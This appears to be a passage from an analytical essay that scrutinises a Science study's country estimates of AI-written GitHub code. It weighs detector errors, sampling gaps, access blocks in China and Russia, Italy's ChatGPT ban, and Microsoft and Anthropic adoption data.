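| | Published share | True positive rate needed |
|---|---|---|
| France | 24% | 76% |
| Germany | 23% | 73% |
| India | 20% | 65% |
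| Russia | 15% | 51% |
| China | 12% | 43% |

A moderate loss of accuracy could account for the French and German gaps. For China, the detector would have to miss more than half of all AI-written functions. A constant loss would not change the measured timing of a country's growth, since it would lower every year's estimate by the same proportion. The timing would be wrong only if the detector got worse over the period, for instance because Chinese programmers moved from OpenAI's models to domestic ones in 2023 and 2024.

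### Code from unfamiliar models

This is most likely to have happened in China, where OpenAI blocks access and Chinese companies offer their own models. The detector, at least in the preprint, was trained to recognize AI-written code using only the output of OpenAI's models.

Earlier detectors of this type give some cause for concern. *An Empirical Study on Automatically Detecting AI-Generated Source Code* (2024) tested GPTSniffer, whose design Daniotti and colleagues closely followed. It was right every time on one set of C++ problems that ChatGPT had solved, but its accuracy on code from other models was about 50%, no better than chance. *MultiAIGCD* (2025) trained several detectors on code from all but one of its language models, then tested them on the one left out. The detectors did best on OpenAI's GPT-4o and worst on Meta's Llama and OpenAI's o3-mini. So code from an unfamiliar model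 can be hard to detect even if the model isn't Chinese, and even if the detector was trained on another model from the same company.

*AICD Bench* allows a rough estimate of how much detection errors could lower China's figure. The paper tested a detector called ModernBERT, trained to identify which family of models had written a piece of code, or whether a person had. It mislabelled as human 14.5% of code from DeepSeek's models, 11.3% from the Chinese company Alibaba's Qwen models, and 0.6% from OpenAI's models. If the *Science* study's detector had the same error rates, and DeepSeek's models had written all the AI code in the Chinese sample, China's true share would be about 14% instead of 12%.

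This may overstate the accuracy of the study's detector, because ModernBERT had seen code from DeepSeek and Qwen in training. ModernBERT did worst on StarCoder, a family of openly available models. It classified 47.6% of StarCoder's code as human-written, probably because StarCoder's makers trained it mostly on human-written code. Even that error rate would not close the gap. If a country's programmers used only StarCoder, a reading of 12% would mean a true share of about 23%, and it is very unlikely that Chinese programmers relied on it alone.

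Other results suggest that detectors can work on unfamiliar models. *AICD Bench* cites an earlier benchmark, CodeMirage, on which detectors trained for the task scored above 80% even on code from models absent from their training data. The most direct evidence is Daniotti and colleagues' test on DeepSeek-V3, one of four newer models on which their detector was only "somewhat" less accurate. But V3 was released too late to affect the Chinese sample, and the older Chinese models that programmers used may have written code in a different style.

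Some detectors fail in the opposite direction, by labelling too much code as AI-written. *Code Detectors Have a Half-Life* (Djire, 2026) tested GPTSniffer on eight solutions to each of 18 programming problems, one written by a person and seven by AI systems, and it labelled almost all of them as AI-written. The test was small, and a detector that behaved this way on GitHub could not have produced an American series that starts at zero and jumps after ChatGPT's launch. But Djire also found that the accuracy of a much better detector depended on which tool wrote the code. GPT-5-mini, a general-purpose model prompted to classify the code, was right 96% of the time when the AI code came from ChatGPT and 76% of the time when it came from GitHub Copilot. Countries whose programmers prefer different tools could therefore get different readings, even if all the tools are American.

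### Unfamiliar kinds of code

Programmers in different countries may also write different kinds of code. In *AICD Bench*, detectors' scores fell more when the type of code changed than when the programming language did. On a scale where 1 is perfect, detectors trained on solutions to algorithm problems averaged 0.63 on similar code and 0.20 on research code and general software in the same languages. Random guessing scored about 0.46 over the whole test.

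Most of this damage probably came from false positives. When the researchers looked for examples that every detector had misclassified, they found only human-written code labelled as AI-written. That code was unlike the human code in the training data, but it had no obvious signs of AI.

If the study's detector has the same weakness, it would overestimate the share of AI-written code in countries whose programmers write unusual code, but this would not explain the low estimates for China and Russia. The error would also appear in 2019 and 2020, unless the unusual projects began later. The study's detector also had an advantage here because many of its human examples came from GitHub, as did the code that Daniotti and colleagues wanted to classify.

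Programmers in one country might also rework AI's suggestions more thoroughly than programmers in another, which would make their AI use harder to detect. *AICD Bench* includes hybrid code, which a person wrote and a model then completed or rewrote. ModernBERT labelled only 2.2% of it as human, so mixing human and AI code does not necessarily hide the AI use. But nobody in that test edited the model's code afterwards, as a careful programmer would before committing it.

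### Comments in Chinese and Russian

The detector's input includes a function's comments, the notes that programmers leave for human readers, so it could underestimate AI use in countries where people write comments in languages other than English. Daniotti and colleagues generated their AI examples from English descriptions, so the comments in them were presumably in English. The human examples from GitHub would have included some comments in Chinese or Russian. A detector trained on both could easily learn to treat Chinese characters as a sign of a human author.

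AI-written code does contain human languages other than English. *Large Language Models for Code Generation from Multilingual Prompts* (Afrin, Midolo and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of three models on 460 programming tasks in English, Chinese, Hindi, Spanish and Italian. The models mostly used English for variable and function names, but their comments often mixed English with the language of the request. Non-English requests also tended to produce simpler code with more breaches of style conventions, so removing the comments might not remove every difference from code requested in English.

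The effect would have to be very large to explain China's position. Suppose the detector had the same illustrative error rates but classified every function with a Chinese comment as human-written. For a true share of 29% to read as 12%, about 41% of all functions in the Chinese sample, by people and AI alike, would need such comments. The detector would then also produce fewer false positives in China, and the Chinese reading for 2020 would be about −5%. Unlike a simple failure to recognise Chinese models, this problem would therefore be visible in the early data.

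*Write in English, Nobody Understands Your Language Here* (Bhuiyan, Bala Kumar and Staicu, 2026) examined 62,500 GitHub projects and found that the share of comments in languages other than English rose from 3.6% in 2015 to 11.9% in 2025. The share among Chinese programmers must be much higher than in this worldwide sample. Detectors may rely on comments less than one would expect, though. In *Distinguishing LLM-generated from Human-written Code by Contrastive Learning* (2024), researchers removed the comments from their test code, and the performance of the detectors they had trained remained fairly stable. This result doesn't show whether the detectors would perform as well on code with comments in another language.

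Russia and China would come last in the ranking whether the detector misses more AI-written code there or programmers there use AI less. They are the two countries in the study where programmers are most likely to write comments in a non-Latin script, and also the two where OpenAI and Anthropic block access. A direct test would be to take functions that Chinese and Russian programmers wrote before 2021, have locally popular models rewrite them from descriptions in Chinese and Russian, and count how many of the rewritten functions the detector catches.

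### Chinese programmers on Gitee

Even a perfect detector can measure only the code it is given, and the study leaves out Gitee, a Chinese site similar to GitHub where many Chinese programmers share their work. Daniotti and colleagues acknowledge that this may distort their estimate for China.

They don't say in which direction the bias runs, and it could be either. Programmers on Gitee might use Chinese AI tools heavily, in which case 12% is too low for the whole country. But a programmer in China who works on GitHub, an American site, probably reads English well and may already have a VPN, and both make it easier to use ChatGPT. If so, AI users are overrepresented among China's programmers on GitHub, and the real gap is wider than 17 points.

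Including Gitee would close the gap only if its programmers used AI far more than American programmers do. If half of China's public Python functions are on Gitee, AI would have to write 46% of those to raise the national average to the American level of 29%. If only a quarter are on Gitee, AI would have to write 80% of them.

### Old locations and Russian emigrants

Out-of-date profile locations tend to make countries look more alike, because each country's sample then includes some people who live and work in another country. For example, if 10% of the functions in the Russian sample came from people who now live in Germany and use AI at the German rate of 23%, the share for those still in Russia would be about 14%, not 15%. Out-of-date profiles are therefore a poor explanation for the gaps and may make them look smaller than they are.

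Emigrants who do update their profiles have a different effect, which matters mostly for Russia. Many programmers left after the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Johannes Wachs, a co-author of the study, had earlier tracked very active GitHub developers who were in Russia in 2021. By November 2022, about 11% of them listed a new country and another 13% had removed or obscured their location. Those who left had been more active than those who stayed.

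Both groups drop out of a Russian sample based on profiles. If they use AI more than their former colleagues, Russia's 15% is lower than it would have been without the war. But even if all of them used AI at the American rate, including them would raise Russia's figure only to about 18%, or about 20% if each of them wrote twice as many functions as the developers still in the sample.

Whether to put them back depends on the research question. A study of AI use in Russia should leave out people who now work in Cyprus, because they are no longer part of Russia's workforce. It should count people who still live in Moscow but have deleted "Moscow" from their profiles, but the study has no way to find them.

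### Public code and company code

Most professional programmers write code that their employers keep private. Daniotti and colleagues argue that their results are still relevant to private code, because most commercial software relies on open-source code and because programmers use GitHub to show employers what they can do.

The study's American estimate matches Microsoft's and Amazon's claims only loosely. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said in April 2025 that software had written perhaps 20% to 30% of the code in some of the company's projects. The study's 29% for the United States falls within that range, but so do its figures for France, Germany and India. Nadella was also speaking about several programming languages, a few months after the study's data end, and didn't say whether he was counting lines or functions. Companies that sell AI coding tools also have an obvious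 reason to choose a generous measure.

Both companies are American, so a similar claim from a German carmaker or a Chinese internet company would be more useful for judging the gaps between countries. The AI-written share could differ between company and public code by more in one country than in another. Chinese firms might provide their staff with a domestic coding assistant that volunteers rarely use. Their private code would then have a higher AI-written share than Chinese code on GitHub, and the study would overstate the American lead in company code. It would understate that lead if German firms banned AI tools at work to protect trade secrets while their programmers used them freely on their own projects.

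Measuring only Python code adds a similar uncertainty. If Python is used mainly by students and data scientists in one country and by professional web developers in another, the study compares occupations as well as countries. Daniotti and colleagues warn that AI use may differ in other programming languages.

### Differences in experience

American newcomers to GitHub used AI for 37% of their code, while veterans used it for 27%. A country with a higher proportion of veterans should therefore have a lower share of AI-written code, even if its programmers use AI as much as Americans with the same experience.

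Differences in experience can explain very little of the gaps. If the American rates held everywhere, the lowest possible share would be 27%, in a country made up entirely of veteran programmers. That is only two points below the American average and 15 points above China's, so experience accounts for at most about two of the 17 points between them.

For a country with many newcomers, adjusting for experience widens the gap instead. Bhuiyan and colleagues note that India is among the countries where GitHub has grown fastest. If half of India's programmers were newcomers and half veterans, the American rates for those groups would predict a share of 32%. India would be 12 points below that prediction, compared with nine points below the actual American share. The study also counts experience from a person's first activity on GitHub, so a Chinese programmer who spent ten years on Gitee before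 joining would be counted as a beginner. This would also raise the share predicted for China.

The American rates may not hold elsewhere. Experienced Chinese programmers might avoid AI much more than experienced American programmers do. But that would be a real difference in how people with similar experience work in the two countries, and it would itself need explaining. Gender is even less likely to explain the gaps, since Daniotti and colleagues found no difference in AI use between American men and women.

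### Several distortions at once

The distortions could add up if they all lowered China's figure. If the detector catches 70% of AI-written code in China and 90% in the United States, China's share on GitHub rises from 12% to 16%. Suppose also that a quarter of China's public Python functions are on Gitee and that AI writes 29% of those. The national figure is then about 19%. If, finally, all Chinese programmers are veterans, the fair comparison is with the 27% for American veterans, which leaves a gap of about eight points, a little under half of the original 17.

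Measurement error could more easily produce the smaller gaps. If the detector caught only 70% of AI-written code in France, the corrected French figure would be 32% rather than 24%, which is above the American figure. There is less reason to expect such a failure in France, where programmers could use OpenAI's models throughout and write in the Latin alphabet. But a shortfall of 14 percentage points in the true positive rate for French code would erase the American lead, and no published test of the detector compares French and American code.

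## Blocked access and regulation as explanations of the gaps

Even if several measurement errors all lowered China's figure, about eight points of the 17-point gap between China and the United States would remain. One obvious explanation is that OpenAI and other American companies did not offer their models in China or Russia. The published paper also gives this explanation, although the preprint gave a different one.

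### How the authors' explanation changed

The June 2025 preprint of *Who is using AI to code?* suggests that the American lead might come from differences in regulation or from sanctions. It describes sanctions as only a weak barrier for individuals but says they might matter more inside firms. For regulation, it cites two studies of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, one about innovation in apps and the other about the data industry. Neither study is about AI coding tools.

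In *Science*, Daniotti and colleagues write that use may be lower "in countries like China and Russia" because of differences in supply and demand. On the supply side, OpenAI, Anthropic and other providers block access. On the demand side, censorship limits local use, although many people connect through VPNs. This new explanation omits regulation and sanctions. It is more specific, but it covers only two of the five countries behind the United States.

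In the Complexity Science Hub's announcement, Johannes Wachs said the American lead is "no surprise" because the leading models come from the United States. But ChatGPT became available in France and India at the same time as in the United States, so its American origin doesn't by itself explain why French and Indian programmers used it less.

Counting censorship as a difference in demand is a little odd, because a government that blocks a website makes it harder to reach, just as a provider does when it refuses foreign users. Censorship would lower demand only if it made people want the service less, perhaps because they had never got used to it. There is some evidence of this for news. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) cites a field experiment in which giving Chinese internet users tools to get round censorship did not by itself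 increase their demand for uncensored information. This result may not apply to coding tools, since a programmer with a bug to fix may be more motivated.

### Which services were available

Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy (2024), in *Where there's a will there's a way*, used archived copies of OpenAI's list of supported countries and news reports to determine which countries had legal access to ChatGPT and when. China and Russia had no legal access at launch and still had none when the paper appeared in June 2024. The United States, France, Germany and India are not among the restricted countries. Opening an account in the early months required both an IP address and a phone number from a supported country.

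Google's Gemini was also unavailable in China and Russia in early 2024. China's government imposed its own restrictions, and *Between Regulation and Accessibility* (2025), a study of Chinese university students, lists Gemini, Claude and Copilot among the services the government banned. "Copilot" could mean GitHub Copilot or Microsoft's general chatbot. The difference matters because GitHub Copilot ran on OpenAI's models, so if it worked in China, programmers there could get OpenAI's code suggestions in their editors without using ChatGPT.

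Programmers can also reach a model through an API, a connection that lets other software send it requests. They need an API to build a model into their own tools. OpenAI's list of countries where it supports API access includes the United States, France, Germany and India but not China or Russia. OpenAI warns there that it may suspend the accounts of people who use the API elsewhere.

*OpenAI Blocks China and Elsewhere*, citing the Chinese newspaper *Securities Times*, reports that OpenAI at first enforced its country restrictions lightly, although it blocked requests when it detected a VPN. In June 2024 OpenAI announced stricter measures against API traffic from unsupported countries, starting on 9 July. Caixin's *OpenAI Enforces Harsher API Restrictions on Unsupported Countries* (2024) names China, Russia, Iran and North Korea among those affected. The Chinese companies Alibaba and Zhipu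 AI responded with notices encouraging developers to switch to their products, according to BNN Bloomberg (2024).

The API block therefore covers only the last six months of the *Science* study's data, and the yearly estimates for China and Russia can't show whether growth slowed after July.

Chinese programmers also had a legal domestic alternative for part of the period. Baidu released its chatbot, Ernie Bot, to invited users in March 2023 and to the general public at the end of August, 16 months before the study's data end. The AI-written shares of 12% in China and 15% in Russia must come from some mixture of domestic models and foreign models reached despite the blocks. OODA Loop's *OpenAI to further block access by mainland China, Hong Kong-based developers* reports that ordinary users in China turned to VPNs and third-party apps, while developers sent their requests through proxy servers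 abroad.

### Italy's four weeks without ChatGPT

Countries with and without ChatGPT differ in many other ways, so comparing them is a poor way to measure the effect of a block. A sudden change in access within one country is more informative. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns, and the service returned four weeks later.

Researchers have studied this natural experiment using difference-in-differences. They measure how much the activity of Italian GitHub users changed after the ban, then subtract the change among users in similar countries over the same days. The difference is the estimated effect of the ban, assuming nothing else affected Italy differently at the time.

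In 2024, Kreitmeir and Raschky replaced their 2023 paper with a larger analysis, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, which reaches quite different conclusions. *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) studies the same ban over a longer period.

| | Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023 | Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024 | Bonabi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub users | Over 8,000 | Over 36,000 | 88,022 |
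| Comparison countries | Austria, France | Austria, France, Spain | France, Portugal |
| Period | About two weeks around the ban | Four workdays before, four after | Eight weeks before, four during, four after |
| Main measure | Releases of finished software | Whether a user was productive on a given day | Number of new projects, commits and proposed changes |
| Overall effect | Down about 50% for two workdays, among users who listed an organisation | No significant change | Down 6.4% |
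| Less experienced users | – | About 10% more likely to be active for two workdays | Down 15.2% |

The 50% drop in the first paper is less dramatic than it sounds, because only about 2.4% of these users released software on a given day and broader measures of their activity showed no significant change. In the 2024 version, the main overall effect was that Italians became about a third less likely to close an issue (a bug report or other task on a project's list). Less experienced users did more work, and projects accepted more of their proposed changes. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that beginners may have been losing time to ChatGPT's mistakes.

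Bonabi and colleagues found nearly the opposite. Novices' output fell sharply, while more experienced users' output didn't change significantly. Bonabi and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the short window of Kreitmeir and Raschky's study. But their own results for the first week of the ban were similar to those for the whole period, so the window can't be the full explanation. The two teams also define inexperience differently. Kreitmeir and Raschky's "less experienced" group is about half of their sample, whereas Bonabi and colleagues' novices are the newest quarter.

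The papers also disagree about which alternatives Italians had. Kreitmeir and Raschky write that Claude and Google's Bard, the forerunner of Gemini, were still accessible. Bonabi and colleagues point out that Bard only reached the European Union in July 2023 and Claude only reached Europe in May 2024. Both papers agree that GitHub Copilot kept working. To see whether Italians had switched to it, Bonabi and colleagues compared projects in programming languages that Copilot fully supported with projects in other languages. Output fell by 5.2% in the first group and 8.5% in the second. They conclude that little switching occurred. The difference is well within sampling error, but some switching would produce a difference in the same direction.

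None of these papers measured how much code AI wrote, so they don't show how far a block lowers the AI-written share. An effect on output is also hard to detect. Suppose that AI was writing 12% of Italian functions before the ban, roughly the American level at the time. Using the *Science* study's productivity estimate, losing all of that help would lower the number of commits by

3.6% × 12 / 29 ≈ 1.5%.

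The 95% confidence interval for Kreitmeir and Raschky's overall result runs from a fall of about 4% to a rise of about 9%. They could easily have missed an effect of 1.5%, even if every Italian programmer had obeyed the ban. Many people evidently got around it, because Google searches for VPNs and the use of Tor, a network that hides a user's IP address, both jumped in Italy.

Italy's ban is also a limited guide to China and Russia because Italians had already been using ChatGPT for four months when it began. People who have never had legal access might be slower to take up AI, but a block that lasts for years gives them much more time to find a way around it.

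### Comparing 147 countries

*Impact of the Availability of ChatGPT on Software Development* (Quispe and Grijalba, 2024) compares 120 countries where ChatGPT was available with 27 where it wasn't. It uses GitHub's public quarterly counts for each country, starting in 2020. Its main measure is the number of pushes (uploads of commits to GitHub) per 100,000 people.

They estimated the effect in three ways. Ordinary difference-in-differences gave an increase of 899 pushes per 100,000 people, compared with a baseline of 741.5. The synthetic control method, which builds a comparison from a weighted mix of countries with similar earlier trends, gave an increase of 595, which was not statistically significant. Combining the two methods gave a significant increase of 646. The numbers of developers and projects rose significantly only in the first analysis.

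These estimates are too large to be the effect of ChatGPT. They imply that access increased pushes by 80% to 121%, but in field experiments by Cui, Demirer and colleagues, giving developers an AI tool increased code contributions by about 13.6%.

One likely reason is that the outcome is the number of pushes per person rather than a percentage change. Suppose one country grows from 1,000 pushes to 1,500 and another from 100 to 150. Both grew by 50%, but the first gained 450 more pushes. If only the first country has ChatGPT, ordinary difference-in-differences attributes all 450 to ChatGPT. The other two methods reduce this problem if they match earlier trends well, but they can't remove the effects of later events that affected the two groups differently. The countries without ChatGPT also included Russia, which many programmers had left, and China, where many use Gitee instead of GitHub.

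The direction of the results is consistent with blocked access holding programmers back, but the results can't be used to estimate reliably how much of China's or Russia's gap comes from the blocks.

### More use in science where ChatGPT was blocked

Scientists seem to have used ChatGPT more in the countries that blocked it. Bao and colleagues had ChatGPT polish abstracts of scientific preprints from before its release. They trained a classifier to tell the originals from the polished versions, using signs such as ChatGPT's frequent use of the word "delve". By August 2023, the classifier detected ChatGPT in about 22.3% of preprints from China and 11.1% of those from countries with legal access.

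Classifier error probably does not explain the gap. The classifier wrongly flagged between 2% and 4.5% of abstracts from before ChatGPT existed, and its overall rate was no higher in the countries that later lacked access. Ernie Bot cannot explain the gap either, because the gap appeared before Baidu opened the chatbot to the public.

Daniotti and colleagues cite the paper as evidence that many people connect through VPNs, but its main finding is that the blocks did not reduce use. That finding is a problem for the argument that blocks explain China's low share of AI-written code.

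Scientists and programmers have different reasons for using AI, though. A Chinese biologist who has to publish in English gains more from ChatGPT's help with writing than an American biologist does, but programmers in both countries write the same Python. Bao and colleagues tried to account for the need for English by comparing only Asian countries where it is not an official language. Use was still about two percentage points higher where ChatGPT was blocked. This makes it less likely that the need for English explains the whole difference among scientists, but it doesn't show what programmers did.

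Bao and colleagues found a smaller difference in the preprints closest to programming. They analysed biology and medicine separately from a second collection of preprints, about 43% of which were in computer science. After they accounted for subject and month, AI use was 7.9 points higher in countries without legal access in the first collection, but only 2.2 points higher in the second. In the first ten weeks after ChatGPT's launch, use in the second collection was slightly lower in blocked countries. This difference was not statistically significant in the main analysis, but it was when the researchers assigned each paper to the country of its first or last author. The blocks may therefore have delayed people for a few weeks, until workarounds spread. Online sellers soon offered ready-made accounts and foreign phone numbers, and others ran proxy servers.

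Workarounds may also suit occasional use better than constant use. A scientist can connect to a VPN briefly to have ChatGPT polish an abstract, but a programmer may want suggestions all day, so a slow connection or a suspended account is a much bigger nuisance. Kreitmeir and Raschky note that many employers forbid VPNs on their devices, which fits the preprint's suggestion that restrictions matter more inside firms.

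If so, the blocks might reduce how much each person uses AI more than how many people use it. For example, if 60% of programmers in both the United States and China used AI, but the American users left 48% of their functions to it and the Chinese users only 20%, the AI-written shares would be about 29% and 12%, as in the Science study. The study of preprints wouldn't reveal a difference in how much each person uses AI, because it recorded only whether ChatGPT had helped with an abstract.

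### Whether DeepSeek closed the gap

Wachs expected that DeepSeek and other Chinese models might soon narrow China's gap. If blocked access caused much of that gap, a good model without those restrictions should help. DeepSeek's chatbot is free, and the company lets anyone download and adapt its main model.

Many people in China and Russia turned to DeepSeek. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) estimates that it had 89% of the market in China in late 2025 and 43% in Russia. It was also popular in Belarus, Cuba and Iran but had little success in North America and Europe. DeepSeek did best where American services were restricted, which is fairly good evidence that access affects which model people choose. Microsoft sells competing AI products, so it has no obvious reason to exaggerate DeepSeek's success.

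Market share doesn't show how many people use AI, however. In a group of 100 people, DeepSeek would have a 90% share if 9 of 10 AI users chose it, or if 54 of 60 did. The 89% could therefore mean that many Chinese people started using AI, or that existing users switched from ChatGPT and Ernie Bot. Microsoft's figures also cover the general population, and most people who use DeepSeek are not writing code.

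There is less evidence about programmers in particular. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) tracks how quickly GitHub users copied the projects for DeepSeek-R1 and Meta's Llama 3, an American model, in the 31 days after release. It attributes copies made up to hour 17 of the day to China and later ones to the United States. If the times are in UTC, as is standard in GitHub's event records, the "Chinese" hours also include the whole working day in Germany and India and the morning in New York. Also, someone who copies a project may never use the model to write code.

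People in China now have a popular domestic model, but this doesn't establish that the gap with the United States in AI-written code has narrowed since 2024. If programmers in China have good domestic tools and still use AI much less than American programmers, blocked access would become a weaker explanation for the gap. Testing this would require estimates of AI's share of Chinese code from 2025 and 2026.

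### The gap between the United States and Europe

Blocked access can't explain why France, Germany and India trailed the United States, because all three had ChatGPT from the start. India was the furthest behind. On average, AI wrote 22.3% of new functions in the three countries, 6.7 percentage points less than in the United States.

As a rough estimate, if China and Russia would have matched the average of the other three countries without the blocks, the blocks account for about 10 points of China's 17-point gap and 7 of Russia's 14. The rest would need another explanation. This estimate tends to overstate the blocks' effect because it attributes every other difference between the two groups to them, including measurement error. Differences in income and in the kinds of programmers on GitHub could change it in either direction.

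Regulation is a possible reason for the European gap, as the preprint suggested. European programmers had to wait for some products. Google launched Bard in the European Union in July 2023, five months after announcing it, and Claude arrived later still. If regulation caused these delays, it may have slowed European programmers a little. But Europeans could use Copilot, ChatGPT and GPT-4, whose releases coincided with the abrupt rises in the American series. Missing Bard for a few months is unlikely to have put France five points behind by the end of 2024.

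The EU's AI Act is not a good explanation either. It came into force in August 2024, but its first obligations did not apply until February 2025, after the study's data end. Companies might have limited their use of AI in anticipation, but the Act would have given volunteers on public projects little reason to stop using Copilot.

The GDPR applied throughout and was the basis for Italy's ban, but it evidently didn't stop the French from using AI more widely than Americans. Microsoft estimates that in late 2025 the share of people using AI was 44.0% in France and 28.6% in Germany, which are both subject to the GDPR, and 28.3% in the United States. These figures cover the whole working-age population a year after the study's data end, so programmers in 2024 may have behaved differently.

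Neither the two GDPR studies cited in the preprint nor the evidence on access shows that regulation caused the European gap in the public code that the *Science* study measured. Regulation could still matter inside companies, whose private code the study leaves out.

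## Usage records and surveys from the same countries

France trails the United States in AI-written code, but a much larger share of its people use AI. In the first quarter of 2026, 47.8% of working-age people in France used generative AI, compared with 31.3% in the United States and 31.1% in Germany, according to Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026). This table puts Microsoft's user shares next to the code study's figures:

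| | AI-written share, end of 2024 | User share, first half of 2025 | User share, second half of 2025 | User share, first quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 29% | 26.3% | 28.3% | 31.3% |
| France | 24% | 40.9% | 44.0% | 47.8% |
| Germany | 23% | 26.5% | 28.6% | 31.1% |
| India | 20% | 14.2% | 15.7% | 17.6% |
| Russia | 15% | 7.6% | 8.0% | 9.5% |
| China | 12% | 15.4% | 16.3% | 16.4% |

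By the second quarter of 2026, the user share was 33.0% in the United States and close to 50% in France, according to 凤凰网's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), a Chinese news report on Microsoft's next release. The United States stayed at 21st in the world, which fits the headline of MediaPost's *Microsoft Tracks AI Adoption, U.S. Stalls* (2026), but its user share rose by 1.7 points in a quarter.

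Apart from France, the six countries rank fairly similarly by user share in early 2026 and by share of AI-written code. France and the United States swap places between the two rankings, as do Russia and China, and the other two keep their places. The Spearman correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings, is 0.89. Only 12 of the 720 possible orders of six countries would match the code study's order this well or better. But the sizes of the gaps between countries are very different. France's user share is about one and a half times the American one, while its AI-written share is about a sixth lower.

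### How Microsoft estimates the user share

Misra, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Diffusion*, explain the method. They work at Microsoft and start with diagnostic data from Windows computers, which shows whether people visit any of 19 AI services, including ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek. They leave out anyone with less than 90 minutes of recorded usage in a month, because such people may do most of their computing elsewhere. They then estimate

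user share = share of Microsoft users who use AI × device factor × mobile factor.

The device factor adjusts for people who have no computer. Misra and colleagues estimate the number of PCs and tablets per working-age person, then scale it so that the country with the fewest devices gets 0.1 and a country at the 90th percentile gets 1. A country halfway between them gets 0.55. If 30% of that country's Microsoft users use AI, then an estimated 16.5% of its population (0.30 × 0.55) uses AI on a computer.

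Misra and colleagues assume that the ratio of mobile to desktop AI use is the same as the ratio for web traffic in general. If mobile and desktop traffic are equal, 16.5% of people use AI on a phone, the same share as on a desktop. Some people use both, so adding the two figures would count them twice. The researchers also assume that using AI on one device makes a person neither more nor less likely to use it on the other, so the overlap is 0.165 × 0.165, or 2.7%. The total share of people who use AI is then 16.5% + 16.5% − 2.7%, or 30.3%.

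They acknowledge that the real overlap is probably larger. If all the phone users in this example also used AI on a computer, the user share would be only 16.5%, so this assumption alone could nearly double the result. The problem is worse in countries where people mostly go online by phone, such as India.

The European figures need a further adjustment because many people there refuse to share diagnostic data. When a country's opt-in rate is below the global average, the researchers mix its measured AI use with the global average. If a country has half the usual opt-in rate, the two figures are weighted equally. If 60% of its Microsoft users used AI and the global average were 30%, the adjusted figure would be 45%.

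This pulls countries with unusual figures towards the middle, so it is unlikely to have created France's high figure and may even have lowered it. But it could exaggerate the nearly 17-point gap between France and Germany if Germans refuse to share their data more often than the French do.

The data are also thin in Russia and parts of China, as Misra and colleagues warn. Their list of AI services includes DeepSeek, Baidu's Ernie Bot and Alibaba's Tongyi Qianwen, but not Doubao, a popular chatbot from ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, so a Chinese person who uses only Doubao would not count as an AI user.

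This makes it hard to interpret what happened after DeepSeek's release in January 2025. Misra and colleagues estimate, using a three-month average, that China's user share rose from 8% to 20% within months while the American share stayed around 25%. If so, DeepSeek brought in many new users rather than only taking them from other chatbots. But Microsoft's later estimate of China's share for the second half of 2025 is only 16.3%. Some people may have stopped using AI or moved to services that Microsoft doesn't count. By early 2026 China trailed the United States by about 15 percentage points, roughly three times the gap at China's peak.

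### Why France can lead in users and trail in code

The different dates don't explain why France is ahead in one ranking and behind in the other. France's user share was already more than 14 percentage points above the US share in the first half of 2025, and Misra and colleagues used data going back to late 2024, when the code study's data end.

More importantly, programmers are a tiny part of the population. Microsoft reports that the United States employed about 2.2 million software developers in 2025, which is roughly 1% of its working-age population. Even if all of them used AI, they would account for only about one point of the 31.3% of Americans who use it. The other 30 points come from people such as students, office workers and people asking for recipes. France could have far more of these users even if its programmers used AI no more than American programmers do.

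The code study indicates that programmers are more likely to use AI than the general population. If all programmers write the same number of functions, the share written by AI can't exceed the share of programmers who use it, even if they use it for all their code. AI wrote an estimated 15% of Russian functions at the end of 2024, when about 7.6% of the whole population used AI, by Microsoft's estimate. Russian programmers on GitHub must therefore have been at least twice as likely to use AI as other Russians, unless AI users write much more code than their colleagues or one of the estimates is wrong. By the same reasoning, Indian programmers were at least 1.4 times as likely to use AI as the general population. Even in the United States, AI's share of functions was slightly above the share of the population using AI.

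Americans might also use AI more intensively, which the percentage of people using it doesn't measure. If 90% of French programmers used AI to write an average of 27% of their functions, and 75% of American programmers used it for 39%, AI would write about 24% of functions in France and 29% in the United States, as in the code study. These usage rates are invented, but they are consistent with Microsoft's figures.

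Microsoft's list of services also covers programmers' tools poorly. It consists almost entirely of chatbots and includes Microsoft Copilot but not GitHub Copilot. A programmer who uses AI only inside a code editor might not be counted as a user. One who works only on a Mac or Linux computer would be counted only through the adjustments for other devices.

The national average may hide large differences within the United States. Microsoft's *United States AI adoption shows steady growth, but distribution remains uneven* describes such differences across the whole population. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) used Anthropic's records to show that people in the District of Columbia used Claude 3.82 times as much as their share of the American working-age population would predict, while the lowest state was at 0.21. California was at 2.13 and accounted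 for a quarter of all American use of Claude. A country can therefore have a modest share of AI users overall but heavy use in places with many programmers.

### Claude use and national income

Appel and colleagues work at Anthropic and analysed a million conversations with Claude from August 2025. They compare countries using the Anthropic AI Usage Index:

index = country's share of Claude use / country's share of working-age people.

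An index of 1 means that a country uses Claude in proportion to its population. The United States has an index of 3.62, France 1.94, Germany 1.84 and India 0.27. The four countries rank in the same order as in the code study.

Anthropic's ranking may fit the code study better than Microsoft's partly because it counts conversations, so it reflects how heavily people use AI as well as how many use it. Claude is also popular with programmers, and computer and mathematical tasks made up 36% of the conversations.

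But the index covers only one company's product, and some of the American lead may be specific to that product. Claude reached Europe late, and French people might prefer ChatGPT or the chatbot from the French company Mistral. The country figures also leave out use through the API, which programmers often use to connect Claude to their own tools.

China and Russia are missing because Anthropic doesn't offer Claude there. The United States had 21.6% of Claude use and an index of 3.62, so its share of working-age people in the calculation was 21.6% / 3.62, or about 6%. It actually has about 4% of the world's working-age people, which implies that the calculation excludes around 30% of them. The exclusion doesn't affect comparisons between included countries, such as France and India, because their indexes use the same total. Anthropic locates users by IP address, so it would count people in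 China or Russia who use Claude through a foreign VPN as users in another country.

Appel and colleagues found that countries with 1% higher GDP per working-age person tend to have about 0.7% more Claude use per person. The relationship is a power law, so a country with twice the GDP per working-age person would have about 1.6 times the use (2^0.7). Misra and colleagues found a similarly strong relationship in Microsoft's data, with a Spearman correlation of 0.83 between GDP per person and user share.

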